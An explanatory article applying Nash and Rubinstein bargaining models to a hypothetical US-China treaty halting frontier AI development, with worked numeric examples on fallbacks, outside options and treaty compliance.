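# Fallback positions and shifting power in bargaining models of AI treaties

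## What would states bargain over in a treaty to halt frontier AI?

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies how parties divide the gains from an agreement, and why they sometimes fail to reach one they would all prefer to no agreement. John Nash gave it a general form in 1950, and political scientists have since used it to explain wars and arms control. It also applies to a treaty under which governments would stop the development of more capable frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems of the day. Some AI researchers want such a treaty, but no state has signed one. A halt here means a state's decision to stop advancing frontier capability within its borders, either alone or under such a treaty. A state that halts alone before it has a treaty may reduce the danger for a while, but it may also weaken its position in the talks, and the treaty it seeks may be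 impossible to sustain.

### What a halt treaty would limit

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, wrote a full draft of such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they argue that developers are not on track to make it safe before they build it. Their proposed halt could last decades.

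The main limit is on the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps a chip performs). Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. By the estimates Scher and colleagues use, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so no developer could train either model again. People could keep using existing AI.

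Better algorithms can raise capability without more chips, so the draft also restricts research that leads towards superintelligence or that would make cheating harder to catch. Verification would rely mostly on monitoring chips. Governments would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and give inspectors physical access to data centres. Outside monitored sites, nobody could gather more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the treaty. States that stayed outside it would face sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of their projects.

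In this setting, the leader is the United States, which has the most capable AI, and the follower is China, its nearest rival. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the closest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the two countries halted together but nobody enforced the pact on the rest of the world, the next closest developer would catch up, likely in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues therefore want every country to join the treaty, and they do not argue for any country halting alone.

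Negotiators can change nearly all of these terms, and a change usually helps one side more than the other. Scher and colleagues expect negotiators to revisit the thresholds. They acknowledge that the agreement would give up the American technological lead and that inspections could expose sensitive information. The leading country might ask for something in return for its lead, such as stricter inspections. The follower might ask for chips, or for a ceiling high enough that it could still catch up.

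### Where the talks stand

The reported agenda between the US and Chinese governments includes nothing close to a halt. They held a first dialogue on AI during their September 2026 trade talks, according to the Chinese Commerce Ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Just before the two presidents met in Washington that month, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but narrower cooperation was possible. Narrower cooperation followed on September 25, when the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI) and a channel for each country to alert the other to serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents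 would count. The official texts, quoted side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), schedule the next exchange "by November" in the American version and "in November" in the Chinese.

Expectations for that round were modest. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed three likely topics: a shared scale for grading AI risks, rules on which incidents to report and how fast, and including more countries in the discussion. On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added the exchange of methods for testing models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

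Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi asked for coordination against the security risks of AI and for AI to remain under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The main result on AI came out a day later, when Bessent said in a television interview that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation. Neither government had explained how this would work, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). It is unclear whether officials also held the formal November round of the AI dialogue. Five days after the summit, Gilad Abiri still described the round as set for that month in a Caixin opinion piece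 on what the dialogue should take up next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Meanwhile the United States, the leader, is trying to stay ahead. In the week of the summit, its Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, also reports Bessent's argument that a technological lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. An American halt would reverse that policy, so it matters what concessions the reversal would require.

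### Payoffs, surplus and the bargaining range

Game theorists use numbers called payoffs to measure how much a side values each outcome. A payoff takes into account everything the side cares about, including security, wealth and the risk of catastrophe. When an outcome is uncertain, its payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. For example, an equal chance of 90 or −10 has a payoff of 40.

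In an invented example, a halt treaty would be worth 10 units a year to the leader and the follower together. Without one, the leader would get 4 a year and the follower 2. To add up payoffs from different years, we need a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives today's value of one unit received a year from now. If it is 0.9, a unit next year is worth 0.9 today and a unit the year after is worth 0.81. One unit a year forever, starting today, is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

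| | Each year | Worth today |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty, both sides together | 10 | 100 |
| Leader without a treaty | 4 | 40 |
| Follower without a treaty | 2 | 20 |
| Surplus | 4 | 40 |

What a side gets if there is no agreement is its fallback. The surplus is the amount by which the treaty beats the two fallbacks added together, here 100 − 60 = 40. The bargaining range is the set of deals that both sides prefer to no deal: any division that gives the leader more than 40 and the follower more than 20. (The example assumes that the two can pass value back and forth one for one by adjusting the terms. Inspection rights and chip quotas are lumpier than that.)

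A leader confident of winning the race safely might value its fallback at 85. Together with the follower's 20, that makes 105, which is more than the treaty is worth, so there would be no range of terms that both would accept. In this model, much of the dispute over whether AI is dangerous is a dispute over the value of the fallbacks. The worse a government expects an unrestrained race to turn out, the lower its fallback and the larger the surplus from stopping.

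Inside the range, the outcome depends on how the two sides bargain. Theorists look for an equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. Suppose the leader makes a single offer and the talks end if the follower refuses. The follower does no better by rejecting 20 than by accepting it, so in equilibrium the leader offers 20 and keeps 80. The follower could threaten to refuse anything under 50, but refusing an offer above 20 would leave it worse off, and theorists discount threats of that kind. If the follower makes the single offer, the leader gets 40 and the follower 60. Nash's solution, which splits the surplus equally in a case this simple, gives the leader 60 and the follower 40.

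Whether a weaker fallback hurts the leader depends on the bargaining rules. If the leader's fallback drops from 40 to 30, the leader loses the full 10 when the follower makes the offer, but still gets 80 when the leader makes the offer.

### Dividing the gains and keeping the deal

The example has so far assumed that a signed treaty stays in force. But no court or police force can make the United States or China comply, so each would have to find compliance worthwhile year after year.

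Suppose they agree that the leader gets 60 and the follower 40, or 6 and 4 a year. Either side can secretly resume development. The other finds out after a year, the treaty ends, and both return to their fallbacks. Let *g* be the value of that secret year to the side that cheats, including any lasting head start. The follower gets 40 by complying. By cheating, it gets *g* now and its fallback of 20 from next year on, which is worth 18 today, so it complies if *g* is no more than 22. The leader gets 60 by complying and *g* + 36 by cheating, so it complies if *g* is no more than 24.

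Better terms can help a little. If the two states shift the division by one unit, to 59 for the leader and 41 for the follower, the treaty survives a temptation of up to 23 on either side. No division works beyond that, because the leader needs at least *g* + 36 and the follower at least *g* + 18, and these add up to more than the available 100 once *g* passes 23. If the states are less patient, with a discount factor of 0.5 and the same yearly payoffs, the largest temptation any division can withstand falls from 23 to 7. A government that thinks mainly about the next election, or that expects the race to be over in two years, might discount the future roughly that heavily.

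A deal can thus fail even when it lies well inside the bargaining range, because one side will later gain by breaking it and nobody can prevent the breach. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

### The two claims

One argument against halting first is that a state that halts before it has a treaty weakens its fallback and so gets worse terms when the gains are divided. This requires two things to be true. First, the halt must lower what the state would get if talks failed, which depends on how quickly the rival catches up and how easily the halted state could start again. Second, the lower fallback must change the terms, which happens under some bargaining rules but not others, as the single-offer example showed.

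The other claim is that AI shifts power between states so fast that no treaty would last, whoever halts first. In the example, this means *g* is above 23, so a year's secret progress is worth so much that one side or the other will always pursue it.

Either claim could be true without the other. Suppose the leader halts early, which lowers its fallback to 30 and its share of the treaty from 60 to 55. The first claim is then correct. But if a secret year is worth only 10, the treaty lasts, because the leader gets 55 from complying and 37 from cheating, while the follower gets 45 and 28. Now suppose the leader can restart so easily that halting early doesn't lower its fallback, and the division stays at 60 and 40. If a secret year is worth 25, both sides gain by cheating (61 against 60 for the leader, 43 against 40 for the follower), and no other division saves the treaty. It would also have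 failed if neither side had halted early.

The two claims also call for different responses. If only the first is right, states should sign a treaty before they halt development. If the second is right, the order hardly matters, since good terms are worth little in a treaty that nobody keeps. It is then more useful to make *g* smaller, for instance by catching a cheat in a month instead of a year. The claims are still connected, because a side that accepted poor terms has less to lose by breaking them. When the temptation to cheat is close to the limit, a bad bargain can therefore make the treaty fail.

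## How does a weaker fallback change the split in Nash's model?

In Nash's model, a state that lowers its own fallback by one unit loses half a unit from its share of the deal. It loses another half unit for every unit it adds to its rival's fallback. A leader that halts before it has a treaty may both lower its own fallback and raise the follower's. But a halt can instead lower the follower's fallback, and then the leader may lose nothing.

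### Nash's axioms

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) models a negotiation as the set of payoff pairs that two sides could reach by agreement, plus the pair they get if they fail to agree, called the disagreement point. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008), a survey, notes that a deal needs the consent of both sides, while either can cause disagreement alone. Its main example is a country negotiating its tariffs as it joins the European Union.

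Nash assumed that both sides are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. Offers and counter-offers do not appear in the 1950 model. Nash instead wrote down conditions that the result ought to meet, which economists now call axioms. In plain words:

- The two sides do not settle on a deal if another available deal would be better for both.
- If their positions are interchangeable, they get the same.
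- The units in which we measure each side's payoff make no difference to the deal.
- If they would choose a deal from a large set, they would still choose it after some of the other deals dropped out.

Only one rule meets all four conditions. Under this rule, the two sides choose the deal with the largest product of their gains. A side's gain is its payoff from the deal minus its payoff at the disagreement point.

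To prove this, we take the deal with the largest product of gains and rescale the payoffs so that each side gains 1 from it. No available deal can then have gains totaling more than 2. If one did, the sides could agree on a lottery with a small chance of that deal and a large chance of the original one, and the product would rise above 1. So all the available deals fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which the gains never total more than 2. In that larger set, the first two axioms imply that the sides pick the deal that gives each of them 1. By the last axiom, they still pick it when we take away the extra deals.

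Economists disagree about the last axiom, but this doesn't matter when two sides divide a fixed sum and value their shares in the same way. Rasmusen (2020) points out in *Back to Bargaining Basics* that the first two axioms are then enough for an equal split.

### Half the surplus each

Suppose a treaty is worth *V* to the two sides together, and they can pass value back and forth one for one. Call the leader's fallback *dA* and the follower's *dB*. If the leader gets *a*, the follower gets *V* − *a*, and the product of their gains is

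(*a* − *dA*) × (*V* − *a* − *dB*).

The two factors always add up to the surplus, *V* − *dA* − *dB*, so their product is largest when they are equal. Setting them equal gives

*a* = (*V* + *dA* − *dB*)/2.

Each side gets its fallback plus half the surplus. For a given *V*, only the difference between the fallbacks affects the division. If both fallbacks drop by 10, the surplus grows by 20, so each side's half grows by 10 and both end up with what they had before.

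Suppose a treaty is worth 100 and, if both states race, the leader's fallback is 30 and the follower's is 20. The table compares this case with two possible results if the leader halts before the talks.

| | Leader's fallback | Follower's fallback | Surplus | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 30 | 20 | 50 | 55 | 45 |
| Leader halts and the follower gains ground | 15 | 30 | 55 | 42.5 | 57.5 |
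| Leader halts and the follower loses the progress it was copying | 20 | 10 | 70 | 55 | 45 |

When the follower gains ground, the leader's share falls by 12.5, of which 7.5 comes from the drop in the leader's own fallback and 5 from the rise in the follower's. When the follower instead loses the progress it was copying, both fallbacks drop by 10 and the leader still gets 55. The halt increases the surplus from an agreement in both cases, even though it reduces the leader's share in the first.

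The axioms don't explain why a tough negotiator would settle for half the surplus. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, added an argument based on bargaining moves, which Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) set out in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*. Both sides name a demand simultaneously. Each side gets what it asked for if the demands are compatible, and its fallback if they aren't. Many pairs of demands are stable, such as 55 and 45 or 70 and 30. Nash narrowed them down by supposing that neither side knows exactly how much there is to share, so that asking for more raises the risk of failure. At 70 and 30, the leader would lose a gain of 40 if bargaining failed, and the follower a gain of only 10. The leader then has reason to ask for less and the follower to ask for more, until both stand to lose the same amount. As the uncertainty shrinks, the result approaches an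 equal split of the surplus. A better fallback helps a side in this game because that side has less to lose if the demands clash.

One side may be a better bargainer than the other. In a weighted version of the rule, which Kıbrıs also describes, the leader gets its fallback plus some fraction *p* of the surplus. If *p* is 0.7, the leader gets 65 when both race and 53.5 when its halt lets the follower gain ground. When its halt costs the follower the progress it was copying, the leader gets 69, so it does better by halting than by racing. A strong bargainer should worry less about its own fallback and more about its rival's. A leader that makes the only offer, as in the single-offer example, has a *p* of 1.

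States also cannot always transfer value one for one. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap goods such as a book, a ball and a pen. Without money, the swap that maximizes the product of their gains is worth 12 to Bill and 5 to Jack. If they could also pay each other, and valued money equally, each would gain 9. Governments bargaining over chip quotas and inspection rights could add trade concessions in place of money.

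If the leader must give up two units for every unit the follower receives, the same calculation shows that a change in the follower's fallback affects the leader's share twice as much as an equal change in the leader's own fallback. When transfers lose value in this way, the split therefore no longer depends on the simple difference between the fallbacks.

### How a halt affects the follower

In the example, whether the leader gets 42.5 or 55 depends on how its halt affects the follower. When the leader halts, the follower faces less danger from the leader's AI and can narrow the gap or pull ahead. But it loses diffusion, the progress it makes by copying or learning from what the leader has developed, and it still runs the risks of its own programme.

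Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, quantifies these effects in an economic model of an AI pause between two countries. The follower starts six months behind, and diffusion accounts for 81 percent of its initial progress. (Gan infers this share from assumptions about the lead and the catch-up time rather than measuring it.) Copying closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month, so diffusion fades slowly after the leader halts and ends only when the follower catches up. From then on, the follower's own research moves at about 13 percent of the speed the leader could reach at full effort.

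So the follower gains on the leader first and feels most of the loss later. Its fallback would drop from 20 to 10 only if it cared more about how fast its AI improves than about its position relative to the leader. That might be true of a country that wants AI mainly for medicine and economic growth. A government that treats AI as a contest for power would probably welcome a leader that stood still, and its fallback would rise.

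The halt may greatly reduce the danger. In Gan's simulation, the chance of a catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race at full speed, and 29 percent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and keeps up its safety research. A catastrophe would hit both countries, so a lower risk raises both fallbacks. If the halt added 10 to each fallback in the running example, making them 40 and 30, the surplus would shrink to 30 and the leader would still get 55.

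This reduction depends on the strong assumption that the first country to finish developing its AI ends the danger from both programmes, perhaps by intervening against the other. Gan also runs the model assuming that each programme stays dangerous until it is itself finished. In that version, even a 24-month pause by both countries leaves the risk at 79 percent, compared with 7 percent under the first assumption. The follower's own programme can therefore cancel most of the safety that a halt by the leader would give both sides.

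Control over advanced AI matters more for the division. In the bargaining part of the model, Gan gives each country a payoff of 1.0 if both race and 2.5 if both pause. If only the follower advances, it gets 3.2 and the leader gets 0.6, because the follower takes all the strategic control. If the countries could transfer value and split the total of 5 from a mutual pause by Nash's formula, the leader would get 2.5 with racing as the fallback. If the leader had already halted alone, it would get (5 + 0.6 − 3.2)/2 = 1.2.

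If the leader could restart in time to keep an equal share of control, and Gan's other values stayed the same, its fallback after a halt would be 2.2 and the follower's 1.6. The leader would then get 2.8, which is more than it gets by racing, because it saves the cost of development while the danger decreases equally for both. In these numbers, the leader loses only because it loses control, so its loss depends on how long a halted leader keeps its advantage (12 months in Gan's main scenario). Gan acknowledges that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence.

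### Is a threat to race credible?

Nash's 1950 paper covers only cases in which neither side can affect the other without the other's consent. This excludes AI races and most treaty negotiations. Abreu and Pearce (2007) point out in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* that two countries' separate policies already affect each other before they sign a treaty on trade or pollution.

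In Nash's 1953 model, each side first commits to a threat, meaning what it will do if there is no deal. The payoffs from carrying out both threats become the disagreement point, and the sides then divide the gains by the 1950 rule. When they can transfer value, the leader wants *dA* − *dB* as large as possible and the follower wants it as small as possible, as *Counter-terrorism analysis using cooperative game theory* (2021) shows in applying the model to a security conflict. The two sides' interests are therefore directly opposed when they choose threats, even though they will go on to cooperate.

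Suppose the follower threatens to race. If the leader also threatens to race, the difference is 30 − 20 = 10. If the leader threatens to halt and the follower would gain ground, the difference is 15 − 30 = −15, so racing is the leader's better threat. If the follower would instead lose the progress it was copying when the leader halts, the difference is again 10 and the leader's two threats work equally well.

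A threat can improve a player's share even when carrying it out would be terrible. If the leader commits itself to a reckless sprint if talks fail, backed by sabotage of the follower's data centres, and this would leave the leader with 0 and the follower with −70, Nash's formula gives the leader 85 and the follower 15. The follower would get 20 in an ordinary race, so this treaty leaves it worse off. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) notes the same possibility in general: a bargain based on threats can leave a player worse off than an equilibrium of the game without a bargain.

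Under one of Nash's 1953 axioms, a player can't gain from having fewer strategies. If halting alone were a good threat, the leader could have threatened it without giving up the option to race. Halting first, if the halt is irreversible, can therefore never improve the leader's terms in this model, and it usually makes them worse.

But the conclusion depends on threats being binding. Binmore and colleagues stress that each side must have committed in advance to carry out its threat if the talks fail, and they share the economist Thomas Schelling's doubts about how often anyone can do that. Without such a commitment, a threat has force only if the side making it would want to carry it out. The leader's threat of a reckless sprint would then have no force, since the leader would get 0 from the sprint and 30 from an ordinary race. Its threat of an ordinary race would still have force, because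 30 is also more than the 15 or 20 it would get from halting alone.

If racing is dangerous enough, however, the leader loses nothing by halting before the talks. Suppose an ordinary race would give the leader only 10, while halting alone would give it 15 and the follower 30. If the talks failed, the leader would halt anyway. The follower knows this, so the disagreement point is already 15 and 30, and the leader gets 42.5 whether or not it halts first.

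Gan works out when racing is worthwhile for a country whose rival is already advancing. (In Gan's game the question comes up after one country catches the other cheating on a pause, but the choice is the same.) Racing pays if

(1 − *p₂*) × *K* > *c* + (*p₂* − *p₁*) × *Y*.

Here, with the values from Gan's illustration in parentheses, *p₂* is the chance of catastrophe if both countries race (0.4) and *p₁* is the chance if only one advances (0.2). *K* is the value of the share of control that a country wins by racing (2), *c* is the extra cost of development (0.6), and *Y* is the value of survival apart from control (1). The left side is 1.2 and the right side is 0.8, so the threat to race is credible. With the other values unchanged, the threat stops being credible once *p₂* rises above about 0.53.

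Gan's simulated risks are well past that point. With a risk of 80 percent for a two-sided race and 29 percent for a halt by the leader, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 1.11. The match is rough because the 29 percent comes from a pause of only 12 months. At those risks, racing would make sense only if complete control of advanced AI were worth more than 11 times as much as survival without it.

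The inequality depends on what governments believe about the danger. The current US government treats a technological lead as a source of safety, so its threat to race is easy to believe. A government frightened enough to halt alone probably had a weak threat to race to begin with, and its rival may have known that. Halting first therefore weakens the bargaining position mainly of a government that would rather race but halts anyway, perhaps as a goodwill gesture or under pressure at home.

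A state can also make a threat more believable by carrying it out while the talks continue. Abreu and Pearce study bargainers who act and make offers in every round, with a small chance that either one is a stubborn type who follows a fixed plan. An ordinary bargainer can imitate a stubborn one by demanding its share from Nash's threat game, accepting nothing less and carrying out its threat until the other side gives in. This guarantees it almost all of that share. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) likewise finds that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated games with contracts than in Nash's one-off game. For an AI leader, though, carrying out the threat during the talks would mean racing throughout them and accepting the danger.

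### What the model leaves out

These models leave out the commitment problem. Abreu and Pearce assume enforceable contracts, and Nash's bargainers simply receive the payoffs they agree on.

Nash also assumed that each side knows the other's preferences, so a halt in his model can't reveal anything. In practice, the follower might learn from a halt how much the leader fears a race, which would help the follower bargain. The halt might also persuade the follower that the danger is real. The follower would then value its own fallback less, and the leader would get better terms.

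Deciding what counts as disagreement is harder. Binmore and colleagues distinguish three ways for talks to fail. One side can walk away and take its best alternative, an outside event can break off the talks, or the talks can drag on forever without a result. Each side's payoff may be quite different in each case. Suppose a leader halts during negotiations but could restart at once if it walked away. While the talks dragged on, the leader would get 15 and the follower 30. After a walkout, the leader would get 30 and the follower 20. Nash's formula then gives the leader 42.5 if the disagreement point is endless talks and 55 if it is a walkout.

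## When does a fallback make no difference in Rubinstein's model?

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a model in which two sides take turns making offers. In this model a fallback often has no effect on the terms, because a rival can ignore it if the side holding it would have to leave the talks for good to collect it and would get more by staying. A halt could then halve the leader's fallback without worsening the leader's terms. But what a side gets while the talks continue does affect the terms, so it matters whether a halted leader would stay halted until there is a treaty.

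### Taking turns to make offers

The leader first proposes a division of the treaty's value. The follower can accept, which ends the game, or refuse and make its own proposal one period later. They alternate until one side accepts, with no deadline, and past offers don't bind either side. The only penalty for refusing is delay. Each side prefers a deal today to the same deal later, and without that preference neither would have a reason to settle.

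Let δA and δB be the leader's and the follower's per-period discount factors, and let the treaty's total value be 1. For now, neither side gets anything until they agree. Let *x* be the leader's share when the leader makes the offer, and *y* the follower's share when the follower makes it.

A proposer offers just enough to make the other side indifferent between accepting now and waiting for its own turn. When the leader proposes, this means

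1 − *x* = δB × *y*,

and when the follower proposes,

1 − *y* = δA × *x*.

Putting the second equation into the first gives *x* = 1 − δB × (1 − δA × *x*), and therefore

*x* = (1 − δB)/(1 − δAδB).

If both discount factors are 0.9, the leader gets 52.6 percent. If the leader becomes more patient and its discount factor rises to 0.95, its share rises to 69 percent. If the follower's discount factor rises to 0.95 instead, the leader's share falls to 34.5 percent.

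The small advantage of going first comes from the time that a refusal wastes, so it disappears as the rounds get shorter, but the advantage of patience remains. If a month's delay reduces the value of a deal by 2 percent for the leader and 1 percent for the follower, the leader ends up with about a third, however quickly they exchange offers. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, applies the same reasoning to anything that makes waiting easier, such as the year's supply of coal that Margaret Thatcher's government had the British Coal Board build up before taking on the miners' union. A government that needs a signed AI treaty before an election is in a weaker position because waiting is harder for it.

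The two equations describe the only equilibrium. To see why, suppose both discount factors are 0.9, and let *M* and *m* be the most and the least that a first proposer can get in any equilibrium. The responder will propose in the next round, so waiting is worth between 0.9*m* and 0.9*M* to it. This means that *M* is at most 1 − 0.9*m* and *m* is at least 1 − 0.9*M*. Together, these bounds imply that *M* is at most 0.526 and *m* is at least 0.526, so both equal 0.526.

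The survey by Binmore and colleagues describes several changes to the model under which this result no longer holds. If each round of delay takes a fixed 2 units out of 100 from the leader and a fixed 1 unit from the follower, the leader gets 1 and the follower gets 99. If the sides can divide the total only in whole hundredths, and both have the same discount factor above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium. The same is true with three equally patient bargainers, even if their discount factor is much lower. These last two cases are a problem for modeling an AI treaty, because chip quotas and inspection rights can't be finely divided and more than two states would have to join. The examples below assume two states and finely adjustable terms.

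### An option to leave

Now suppose that a side can leave the talks for good and take its fallback right after refusing an offer. Economists call this kind of fallback an outside option.

In the running example, the treaty is worth 100, and the fallback if both sides race is 30 for the leader and 20 for the follower. Suppose both sides are very patient, with discount factors of 0.99. Without outside options, the leader would get 50.25 and the follower 49.75. Both would get less by leaving, so neither side's threat to leave is credible, and the fallbacks don't change the split.

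If the follower's option were worth 60, the leader would have to offer 60 to keep the follower in the talks. The leader would have no reason to offer more, so it would get the remaining 40. Under this outside option principle, a side gets either the value of its option or the share it would have bargained for without one, whichever is larger. The principle assumes that the two options together are worth less than the treaty, since otherwise at least one side would leave.

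The table compares these results with the splits from Nash's formula when the fallbacks are its disagreement point.

| | Leader's fallback | Follower's fallback | Leader's share if these are outside options | Leader's share by Nash's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 30 | 20 | 50 | 55 |
| Leader halts and the follower gains ground | 15 | 30 | 50 | 42.5 |
| Leader halts and the follower loses the progress it was copying | 20 | 10 | 50 | 55 |
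| Leader halts and the follower expects to win | 10 | 60 | 40 | 25 |

In the first row, where both states race, the leader has a better fallback than the follower, but this doesn't improve its terms, and it gets 50. It therefore loses nothing by halting in the second row. A halt would worsen its terms only if the follower's fallback rose above 50, which means the follower would have to value racing on alone at more than half of what the treaty is worth to both states together.

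A leader with a very good option can also lose from a halt. Suppose it expects to win the race safely and values leaving at 65. The follower must then offer it 65. If a halt reduces this option to 15, the leader's share falls to 50. As the option falls from 65 to 50, the leader loses one unit of its share for each unit of the fall, twice as much as in Nash's formula. Any further fall doesn't reduce its share. The current American government may believe it is in this position.

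Muthoo illustrates the principle with the sale of a house. The seller would accept £50,000, the buyer would pay £70,000, and if they are equally impatient they settle on £60,000. A rival offer of £59,000 doesn't help the seller, because the buyer knows she would rather take £60,000 from him. A rival offer above £60,000 raises the price, but only enough to match it. *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics* (Wickelgren, 2004) argues that scholars often overlook this. According to Wickelgren, most legal bargaining involves alternatives that provide a benefit only after someone ends the talks, and an equal split of the joint gain is then the wrong prediction.

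An option that is weak today can still matter if it will improve. *Strategic Negotiations and Outside Options* (Cunyat, 1998) models an outside option whose value changes over time. The option needs to exceed the bargained share in only one period to affect the deal. Suppose the leader has halted and the follower's option is worth 30 now but will rise to 60 in six rounds and stay there. Working backwards with discount factors of 0.99 gives the follower about 59 today. With discount factors of 0.9, the follower gets about 54, because waiting reduces the value of the better option more.

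The principle also depends on when a side can leave. In the version above, a side can leave only after refusing an offer, so its rival has a last chance to keep it in the talks. If a proposer can also leave as soon as the other side refuses, it can present its offer as final. Cunyat discusses a 1995 model by Ponsatí and Sákovics in which both sides can leave after any refusal. Even an option worth nothing can then affect the result, and many equilibria are possible. At best, the proposer gets everything except the value of the responder's option. In the running example, the leader could get up to 80 if both race, but only up to 70 if its halt has raised the follower's option to 30.

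A choice of partners can also weaken the prediction. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* examines a seller who can trade with either of two buyers. If one buyer values the good at 10 and the other at 4, and everyone is very patient, the principle predicts a price of 5, but the same game also has equilibria with any price from 5 to 10.

### How real bargainers treat an option

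Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, compared two ways of predicting a deal. The older method uses the outside options as the disagreement point in Nash's formula. The second ignores an option unless the bargainer would actually leave to take it, and it performed better in their experiment. If a halted leader's option is worth 15 and the other side's is worth 30, the older method predicts 42.5 for the leader and the second predicts 50.

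A later experiment, however, largely contradicted the game-theoretic predictions. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, systematically combined different discount factors, outside options, chances that bargaining would end and choices of first mover. The bargainers often wasted part of the available gains. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. But when the theory predicted a difference between two conditions, behaviour tended to differ in the same direction.

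These experiments give some reason to think that a poor outside option has less influence than Nash's formula implies, but much less support for exact figures such as 50 and 42.5. A government might also care about fairness or prestige, or misjudge what its rival would do after leaving.

### What each side gets while the talks continue

States can leave a negotiation and return a few months later. They can also keep racing while they negotiate, as the United States and China do now, and so get the payoffs from racing without leaving the talks. In economics, a side's inside option is what it gets in each period without a deal.

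To turn the fallbacks of 30 and 20 into inside options, let the leader receive 3 a year and the follower 2 a year until they agree. With a discount factor of 0.9, those amounts would be worth 30 and 20 if the talks never ended. Suppose the sides make one offer a year and the treaty is worth 100 whenever they sign it. The two indifference conditions become

100 − *x* = 2 + 0.9*y*

100 − *y* = 3 + 0.9*x*,

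where *x* and *y* are now in units of the treaty's value. The solution gives the leader 56.3 when it makes the first offer. If the leader halts and the follower gains ground, the yearly payoffs become 1.5 and 3, and the leader gets 43.9.

In general, the leader gets its inside option, valued as if it lasted forever, plus the surplus divided by 1 + δ. As the rounds get shorter, δ approaches 1 and each side's part of the surplus approaches half. The leader's total share then approaches 55 when both race and 42.5 when it halts, the same as under Nash's formula.

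The same fallbacks now affect the terms because a side can collect its fallback without giving up its share of the treaty, as it would have to in the outside-option version. When the follower refuses an offer, it collects 3 for the year instead of 2, while the leader collects 1.5 instead of 3. The follower therefore loses less by waiting than it did before, and the leader loses more.

Muthoo uses marriage to show how inside and outside options interact. A couple's outside options are their lives after a divorce, and their inside options are their lives in an unhappy marriage. If divorce is unattractive to both, the partner who suffers less from quarrelling gets better terms. If one partner would be well off after a divorce, the value of divorce to that partner determines the terms and the inside options no longer matter.

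A halted leader that could leave the talks and restart is in a similar position. If its inside option is 15 and the follower's is 30, it gets 42.5. If leaving and racing would give it only 30, its threat to leave isn't credible and doesn't improve the deal. But if the halt reduced its inside option to 0 and raised the follower's to 50, bargaining would give it only 25. Restarting would then be better for the leader, so the follower would have to offer 30. The ability to restart limits the leader's losses, even when it can't restore the original split.

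### Which fallback belongs in Nash's formula?

Sides may settle because they dislike waiting or because they fear that the talks will collapse. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) presents a model of alternating offers for each motive. As the pressure to settle becomes very small, the result in both models approaches Nash's solution, but with a different disagreement point in each.

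If the parties settle to avoid delay, the disagreement point is what each would get if the talks went on forever. For an AI treaty, these payoffs are the inside options. If the leader would stay halted throughout the talks, the disagreement payoffs are therefore 15 and 30, and the leader gets 42.5.

In the second model, neither side discounts future payoffs, but each refusal carries a small chance *p* that an outside event ends the talks for good. Muthoo gives the example of a new invention that makes the technology under negotiation worthless. AI talks might collapse because a government falls or a developer in a third country pulls ahead. The disagreement point is what each side would get after the collapse. If both states would race after a collapse, the leader gets 30 + 50/(2 − *p*) when it makes the first offer. This is 55.6 with a 5 percent chance of collapse, and it approaches 55 as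 *p* approaches zero.

A leader that stays halted during the talks but could fully recover its position after a collapse therefore gets 42.5 if delay is the only pressure to settle, and 55 if the risk of collapse is the only pressure. The split also depends on each side's attitude to risk. The side that is more afraid of a collapse tends to get less, because its rival can exploit its eagerness to settle.

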